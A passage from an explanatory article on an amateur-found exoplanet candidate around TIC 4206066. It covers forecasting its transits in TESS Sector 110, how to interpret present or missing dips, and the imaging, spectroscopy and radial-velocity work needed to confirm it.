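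The more useful difference is that NASA's software automatically searches the two-minute data for transits. If the inner candidate's signal passes the threshold of 7.1, the software will also check where in the image the light is being lost. The expected signal-to-noise ratio in an ordinary sector is about 8, so the signal could easily fall on either side of the threshold.

### How to forecast a dip

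A forecast adds a whole number of periods to the time of a known dip:

dip time = reference time + n × period

This example uses an invented reference time, 12:00 on 10 November 2025, for the middle of one dip, and assumes a period of exactly 3.18 days. Sector 110 began about 355 days later, so its first dip would be the 112th after the reference dip. Since 112 × 3.18 is 356.16 days, that dip would be at about 15:50 on 1 November 2026. The next would be at about 20:10 on 4 November, and the eighth and last in the sector at about 22:05 on 23 November.

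The period in the press reports is rounded to 3.18 days, which is too imprecise for a useful forecast. The true value could differ by up to 0.005 days, and an error of that size would grow to more than 13 hours after 112 orbits.

A much smaller error also matters over a long enough time. A planet with a 3.18-day period completes about 919 orbits in eight years. If the period is wrong by 0.0001 days, or less than nine seconds, a forecast made from a dip in 2018 would be wrong by

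919 × 0.0001 = 0.092 days, or 2.2 hours

in 2026. The predicted window and the real two-hour dip would then not overlap at all. A forecast made from a dip in Sector 98 covers only about 108 orbits, so the same error would shift it by 16 minutes.

The older data help because they fix the period. If Rabtsevych could time the dips in each season to within 10 minutes, and Sector 98 by itself gave the period to within one minute, his forecast would have roughly these errors:

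| Data used | Error in the period | Error in the November 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Sector 98 only | 0.0007 days | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| Sector 98 and 2020 | 0.00002 days | 12 minutes |
| Sector 98, 2020 and 2018 | 0.00001 days | 11 minutes |

Adding the 2018 dips improves the forecast only slightly, but it protects against a miscounted orbit. If the planet made 574 orbits between the 2020 and 2025 dips and Rabtsevych counted 573, his period would be eight minutes too long and his forecast dip would be about 14 hours too late. The same mistake would put the 2018 dips more than a day from their observed times, so he should have noticed it.

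### The published times

Rabtsevych posted his forecast on Zenodo (record 23175179) and announced his findings in an X thread on 7 October. Neither Wright nor PCWPlus repeats the forecast times or gives their uncertainties. Wright describes them as the times when the star should dim if one planet is crossing it, so they are probably for the 3.18-day candidate only.

Zenodo dates each deposit and keeps earlier versions after an update, so Rabtsevych can't change the predicted times unnoticed once he has seen the data. He has also promised to report a failed prediction: "If it doesn't, I'll post that too."

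A forecast is a stricter test if it gives the expected depth of the dip and the largest timing error that would still count as a match. Without those limits, a shallow dip several hours late might look like a success. The coverage doesn't say whether he set any.

### How many dips TESS could record

Over 26 days, the inner candidate should transit eight or possibly nine times. The outer one should transit twice, with about a one-in-three chance of a third transit.

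Gaps in the data will probably reduce these numbers. TESS pauses for five hours about every seven days to send its data to Earth, and each pause has about a 9% chance of cutting into one of the inner candidate's dips. Other problems can remove much more data. NASA's *Sector 91* lists only 23.11 days of science data for a sector that lasted from 9 April to 7 May 2025, although planned pauses took up 0.59 days. If Sector 110 lost the same share, TESS would record about seven dips from the inner candidate and two from the outer one.

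Scattered light can spoil some of the remaining data. In Sector 99, when the telescope pointed at the same angle from the plane of Earth's orbit as in Sector 110, NASA found moonlight in Cameras 1 and 2 at the beginning and end of the sector. Based on its likely position in the field, TIC 4206066 should be in one of those two cameras in Sector 110, though moonlight may not reach it at the same times.

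### If the dips are on time

An expected signal-to-noise ratio of 8 from eight dips means that each dip has a ratio of only about 2.8. Observers probably won't see an obvious dip at each predicted time in the new light curve. They will have to fold the data at the forecast period and measure the average dip.

That average could be a very strong test. Because the time, period and star are already fixed, there is one chance for noise to produce a matching dip instead of billions. Even if the noise is 1.5 times larger than expected and the real dips are a sixth shallower than they appeared in the old data, the ratio calculated with the true noise should be about 4.4. Noise alone would produce a dip that strong at the predicted time about once in 200,000 tries.

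On-time dips of about the right depth would practically rule out a false alarm, but not an eclipsing binary, whose eclipses would also be on time. Tripp's candidate also dimmed on schedule in 2026, and it is still not validated.

Sector 110 offers a modest check on whether the dips come from a neighbouring star. It is one of the "rolled" sectors, which began with Sector 99, when NASA turned the field by about 40 degrees. The pixels therefore lie across the star and its neighbours at a different angle than in Sector 98, and may collect a different share of each neighbour's light. If a neighbour is causing the dips, their depth could change. But only a large change would be noticeable, because the average depth in an ordinary sector has an error of about 12%.

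The new data will improve the other measurements only a little. Adding a signal with a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 to one of 14 gives a combined ratio of 16, which reduces the error in the transit depth from about 7% to 6%.

### If they are missing

One missing inner dip would be very weak evidence against the inner candidate. Noise can easily hide a dip with a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.8, and there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one of eight real dips will appear at less than about a third of its true depth.

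A flat average of all eight would be strong evidence against the inner candidate. Under the same pessimistic assumptions about noise and depth, a completely flat average is nearly 20,000 times more likely if there is no signal than if the dips are real. A dip of half the expected depth would be equally likely either way and would leave the question open until TESS observes the star again.

Before giving up on the candidate, Rabtsevych should check that the predicted times did not fall in gaps or bad data, and search the hours around them. How far he can reasonably search depends on the error he stated in advance. If that error was 11 minutes, a dip 20 minutes late is still good evidence, but one six hours late is probably noise.

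The outer candidate is much harder to rule out. If its signal-to-noise ratio just reaches 7.1 over the ten or so transits in the older data, two more transits would have a combined ratio of only about 3.2, or 2.1 if the noise is 1.5 times larger. With the larger noise, a flat average would be about nine times more likely without a signal than with one. If a gap in the data removed one transit, that factor would fall to about three. Given Rabtsevych's existing doubts, a flat average might be enough to drop the candidate for now, but it would not rule out a planet.

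The outcomes for the two candidates are also largely independent. If the 11.13-day dips disappear, the case for a planet at 3.18 days weakens only as far as it relied on a second candidate around the same star.

### No result so far

No result from the November observation appears to be public as of early December 2026. MIT still listed the request as active on 25 November, the day before the sector was due to end, but an active listing means only that the request had not expired.

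The lack of news is not surprising. According to NASA's *Observing dates*, each sector's data must be in the public archive within two months of the end of observations, so the deadline for Sector 110 is 26 January 2027. Rabtsevych gets no early access, because MIT releases data on discretionary targets at the same time as the rest of the sector.

A rougher check may be possible sooner, because MIT also releases a quickly processed version of the full-frame images, usually within a few weeks, and anyone can make a light curve from them. If the star was also in the field of Sector 109, which ended on 31 October, that sector's images could contain about eight more dips from the inner candidate. Nearly all of them would have occurred after Rabtsevych published his forecast, so he could extend it backwards and use them as a second test.

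## Follow-up by professional astronomers

TESS can show that the dips in TIC 4206066's brightness recur at regular intervals, but other telescopes are needed to separate the star from its close neighbours and measure the mass of whatever is crossing it. Wright names no observatory or team that has begun this work, and mentions no follow-up of the star besides the TESS observation. The article quotes Hardegree-Ullman, of the NASA Exoplanet Science Institute, on confirming planets in general, but he doesn't say how convincing he finds this signal.

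Two other amateurs have already had professional help. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI described how they had searched public telescope data with its AI tools and passed their candidates to astronomers. One of them, Kevin Bond, found two promising stars in Kepler data. According to 凤凰网, KIC 5689121 is about half as wide as the Sun and dims every 13.8 days, which would fit a planet 2.4 times as wide as Earth. KIC 6691030 dims every 4.8 days, which would fit a planet smaller than Neptune. *Two Amateur Astronomers Used OpenAI's Codex and Astra* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the other amateur, Ethan Byrd, used OpenAI's Astra model on about 19 million stars and found 49 candidates.

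A SETI Institute astronomer reran Bond's search and recovered both signals, which makes a programming mistake a much less likely explanation for them. A similar rerun would also be the easiest check on TIC 4206066, since it needs only public data, but it would recover an eclipsing binary as readily as a planet. None of the OpenAI candidates has been confirmed, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's Codex, Astra Help Astronomers Spot Possible Exoplanets* (2026).

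### Which star dims

A TESS pixel is 21 arcseconds wide, but a modest ground-based telescope can separate stars one or two arcseconds apart. Observers point such a telescope at the field during a predicted dip and measure the brightness of every star near the target.

They have little hope of seeing the dip in TIC 4206066 itself. Turbulence and thin cloud usually leave errors of several hundred ppm or more, and the dip is probably only 230 to 360 ppm deep. But if a fainter neighbour is responsible, its own light must fall by far more:

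| Neighbour's brightness compared with the target's | Dimming needed for a 230 ppm dip | Dimming needed for a 360 ppm dip |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 0.23% | 0.36% |
| A hundredth | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| A thousandth | 23% | 36% |

A dimming of 23% is easy to see, even in a faint star. If every neighbouring star stays steady through a predicted dip, the dip must come from the target or from something too close to separate from it. This check can miss a faint binary several arcseconds away, because the target's glare can hide it.

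The inner candidate's dips are three days and about 4 hours 20 minutes apart, so each comes later in the day than the last, and about three a month should occur during darkness at any one site. The star is probably in or near Orion, which is highest around midnight in late November and December. Observers in both hemispheres can follow it until about March. Astronomers do much of this work for TESS candidates with the one-metre telescopes of Las Cumbres Observatory, which has sites around the world.

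Amateurs can also contribute. According to NASA, volunteers from two projects, UNITE and Exoplanet Watch, worked with the SETI Institute to detect a transit of the planet TIC 393818343 b. That planet is about as wide as Jupiter and blocks roughly 1% of its star's light, at least 28 times as much as the inner candidate probably does. The volunteers could check stars near TIC 4206066, but they couldn't detect a transit of the star by a planet of 1.4 Earth radii.

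The European Space Agency's CHEOPS space telescope, launched in 2019, could detect a single transit. Its design precision is about 20 ppm in six hours on a magnitude-9 star, or about 35 ppm over two hours. A single 230 ppm transit would therefore have a signal-to-noise ratio of between 6 and 7, compared with about 2.8 in TESS data. Gaps in the observation, when Earth blocks the view, would lower this ratio somewhat.

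### Hidden companions

Air turbulence smears an ordinary image of a star over about an arcsecond. Large telescopes reduce this blur in two ways. Adaptive optics measures the turbulence hundreds of times a second and bends a small mirror to cancel it. Speckle imaging takes thousands of exposures, each too short for the turbulence to change much, and combines them by computer.

Either method can reveal companions about 0.1 arcseconds from a star, if they are not too faint. At the distance of TIC 4206066, that angle corresponds to 3.6 times the distance between Earth and the Sun. About three-quarters of the companions of Sun-like stars orbit farther out than that, so one night of imaging would probably detect a companion if there is one.

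The images would be most valuable for excluding a bright companion, which would make the planet larger than it seems. Faint binaries are harder to exclude. Two equal stars that eclipse each other completely lose half their combined light, so they could cause a 230 ppm dip even if together they were 8.3 magnitudes fainter than the target. Speckle imaging can typically detect companions about five magnitudes fainter than the target at small separations. Adaptive optics can detect fainter ones, especially in infrared light, where the target outshines small red stars by less.

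If imaging does find a companion, astronomers will have to work out which star dims, as Tripp tried to do at GJ 774.

Companions within 0.1 arcseconds of the target can still go undetected. Gaia's measurements should reveal many of them, as should spectra taken over several months. For example, a 0.3-solar-mass star orbiting at twice Earth's distance from the Sun would make a 0.9-solar-mass target move back and forth once every 2.6 years, at up to 5.8 km per second.

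### The first spectra

A single spectrum of TIC 4206066, which would spread the star's light into its colours and show thousands of dark lines, would answer several open questions. It would give the star's temperature, which would show whether its radius is closer to 0.68 or 0.85 of the Sun's and so improve the estimate of the planet's size. The widths of the lines would show how fast the star rotates, and the calcium lines would show how magnetically active it is. A second set of lines would reveal a bright companion.

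A second spectrum would test for a massive object orbiting the star. If a star of 0.1 solar masses circled one of 0.7 every 3.18 days, the larger star would move at up to 17 km per second. Its velocity would differ by about 30 km per second between two spectra taken two nights apart, at well-chosen times. A white dwarf of 0.6 solar masses, which could produce a dip of about the right depth, would make the star move more than four times as fast. Small telescopes can measure these changes, and astronomers often use TRES, a spectrograph on a 1.5-metre telescope in Arizona, for this first check of TESS candidates.

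If the two spectra agreed to within 100 metres per second, the object orbiting TIC 4206066 would have less than about 100 times Earth's mass, roughly the mass of Saturn, so it could not be a star. The spectra would not rule out a faint binary elsewhere in the pixel, because its light would be too weak to detect in them.

If images showed no companion stars, nearby stars stayed steady in brightness and two spectra matched, astronomers could rerun the statistical comparison with far fewer explanations to consider. That might be enough to validate the inner candidate without measuring its mass.

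### Measuring the mass

Suppose the inner candidate has three times Earth's mass and its star 0.7 times the Sun's. The planet and the star both circle their common centre of mass, and the star moves more slowly in proportion to its greater mass. This gives the star's speed in three steps:

1. The planet's orbit has a radius of about 5.62 million km and a circumference of 35.3 million km. To complete it in 3.18 days, or 274,752 seconds, the planet must travel at about 128.5 km per second.
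2. The Sun has about 333,000 times Earth's mass, so the star has 233,000 times Earth's mass and about 77,700 times the planet's.
3. Dividing 128.5 km per second by 77,700 gives 1.65 metres per second.

The star therefore moves at a brisk walking pace around a circle about 72 km in radius. If the planet transits, the orbit is nearly edge-on, so almost all of this speed shows up as motion towards and away from Earth.

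The general formula is

star's speed = 0.0895 m/s × planet mass / (star mass^⅔ × period^⅓)

with the planet's mass in Earth masses, the star's in solar masses and the period in years. At 1.4 Earth radii, the result depends heavily on what the planet is made of:

| Composition | Planet's mass (Earth = 1) | Speed of a 0.7-solar-mass star | Speed of a 0.9-solar-mass star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half water | 1.5 | 0.8 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
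| Earth's mix of rock and iron | 3.5 | 1.9 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
| Large iron core | 5 | 2.8 m/s | 2.3 m/s |

A speed of 1.65 metres per second changes the wavelength of each spectral line by about 5.5 parts per billion. On HARPS, a spectrograph in Chile, this moves a line by about one five-hundredth of a pixel. Astronomers can measure this shift only by averaging thousands of lines and keeping the instrument extremely stable.

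At least five spectrographs could attempt it:

| Spectrograph | Telescope | Design precision | Light collected (HARPS = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARPS | 3.6-metre, Chile | 1 m/s | 1 |
| HARPS-N | 3.6-metre, Canary Islands | 1 m/s | 1 |
| NEID | 3.5-metre, Arizona | 0.3 m/s | 0.9 |
| ESPRESSO | 8.2-metre, Chile | 0.1 m/s | 5.2 |
| KPF | 10-metre, Hawaii | 0.3 m/s | 7.7 |

Astronomers have already attempted a harder mass measurement, that of Gliese 12 b, a planet about as wide as Earth. NCCR PlanetS's *ExoPlanet News No. 197* (2025) lists a paper on the planet's mass, based on data from HARPS-N and other spectrographs. If Gliese 12 b has Earth's mass, it moves its small red star at only about 0.7 metres per second.

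The spectrographs' design precision requires plenty of light. At 35.6 parsecs, TIC 4206066 would have a magnitude of about 8.4 if it is the larger star assumed, and about 10.2 if it is the smaller one. The smaller star would give roughly a fifth as much visible light, so the same exposure would have 2.3 times the error. If HARPS reached 0.8 metres per second on the larger star, it would reach only 1.8 on the smaller one. ESPRESSO's bigger telescope mirror would almost exactly make up the difference.

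Activity on the star's surface can be a worse problem. As the star rotates, one edge moves towards us and the other away. A dark spot near one edge hides some of that edge's light, which shifts the average of all the spectral lines as if the whole star were moving. If the smaller star rotates every 25 days, a spot covering 0.3% of its disc would shift the measured speed by up to about 2 metres per second, more than the planet would. If it rotates every five days, the shift would be about 10 metres per second.

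Astronomers can partly separate a planet's signal from that of starspots because the planet's signal has a known period and starting point. For the inner candidate, the star should approach us fastest about 19 hours after each transit and recede fastest about 57 hours after it, year after year. Spots form and fade, and their signals mostly appear at the star's rotation period and simple fractions of it. The outer candidate's signal is easier to confuse with that of spots, because its 11.13-day period is half of 22.3 days, a plausible rotation period for a K dwarf.

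The number of measurements depends on the total scatter from the instrument, the limited light and the star's activity. If the measurements are spread evenly around the orbit,

error in the star's speed = scatter × √(2 / number of measurements)

To measure 1.65 metres per second with an error of 20%, astronomers would need:

| Scatter of one measurement | Measurements needed | Telescope time at 30 minutes each |
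|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 18 | 9 hours |
| 2 m/s | 73 | 37 hours |
| 5 m/s | About 460 | 230 hours |

The measurements would be a reasonable project for one or two observing seasons if the star is quiet, but probably not worth the time if it is active. The outer candidate would need 2.3 times as many measurements as the inner one for the same mass and percentage error, because its wider orbit makes the star move about a third more slowly.

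A 20% error is about 0.6 Earth masses, which is small enough to distinguish an Earth-like planet from one that is half water, and might be small enough to distinguish it from an iron-rich one. If the measurements showed no motion, they would rule out a rocky planet around the target but could still miss a watery one.

A radial-velocity signal of the right size and timing would be the strongest evidence for a planet, though astronomers would still check the shapes of the star's spectral lines. A faint binary's moving lines can overlap the star's and distort them slightly, which can look like a velocity shift of a metre or two per second. This is one reason to do the imaging first.

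### Why confirmation is slow

Hardegree-Ullman told Wright that the biggest challenge is ruling out false positives, because there are "just so many candidates", astronomers compete for limited telescope time, and some stars are too faint for current instruments to study.

The backlog of unconfirmed TESS candidates is growing. TESS took eight years to reach 1,000 confirmed planets, an average of 125 a year. At that rate, confirming the 4,835 unresolved signals on NASA's list would take almost 39 years if they were all planets. Many are not, and astronomers can often reject those quickly, but other searches keep adding more. The T16 search produced 11,554 candidates at once, according to IFLScience. The title of the team's paper, cited in Live Science's *Scientists identify 10,000 'impossible' exoplanet candidates*, announces one confirmed planet, a hot Jupiter.

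Astronomers compete for telescope time, which favours candidates likely to give a clear result. A planet like the T16 team's hot Jupiter typically changes its star's velocity by 100 metres per second or more, so a few spectra can reveal it. The inner candidate at TIC 4206066 would need much more time on a much better spectrograph, and a committee would want good evidence that the signal is real before granting it.

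Faintness is less of an obstacle for TIC 4206066, which should be at least 200 times brighter than the faintest stars in T16, at magnitude 16. A nearby, fairly bright star with a possible rocky planet is an attractive target, particularly if the first spectra show that it is quiet.

Hardegree-Ullman expects AI to help more with searches and basic checks than with confirmation. He told Wright that AI tools "won't necessarily be helpful in the process of confirming planets". The steps above support his view because most of them require new telescope observations, and software can't calculate a planet's mass without the necessary measurements.

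But AI can help astronomers get more from some of those measurements. In 2022 Zoë de Beurs and colleagues used HARPS-N observations to train a neural network to recognise the effects of solar activity on the Sun's spectrum. The network reduced the scatter in the Sun's measured speed from about 1.75 to 1.04 metres per second. The same improvement on another star would cut the number of measurements needed by almost two-thirds, but other stars are harder because astronomers have far fewer spectra of them.

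The TESS Follow-up Observing Program, a network of professional and amateur observers, coordinates the photometry, imaging and spectra for candidates on NASA's official list. TIC 4206066 could reach that list if NASA's software detects the inner candidate in the new two-minute data. The amateur who found the dips could also submit it to ExoFOP, a website run by Hardegree-Ullman's institute where observers share candidates and follow-up results. Wright does not say whether he has.
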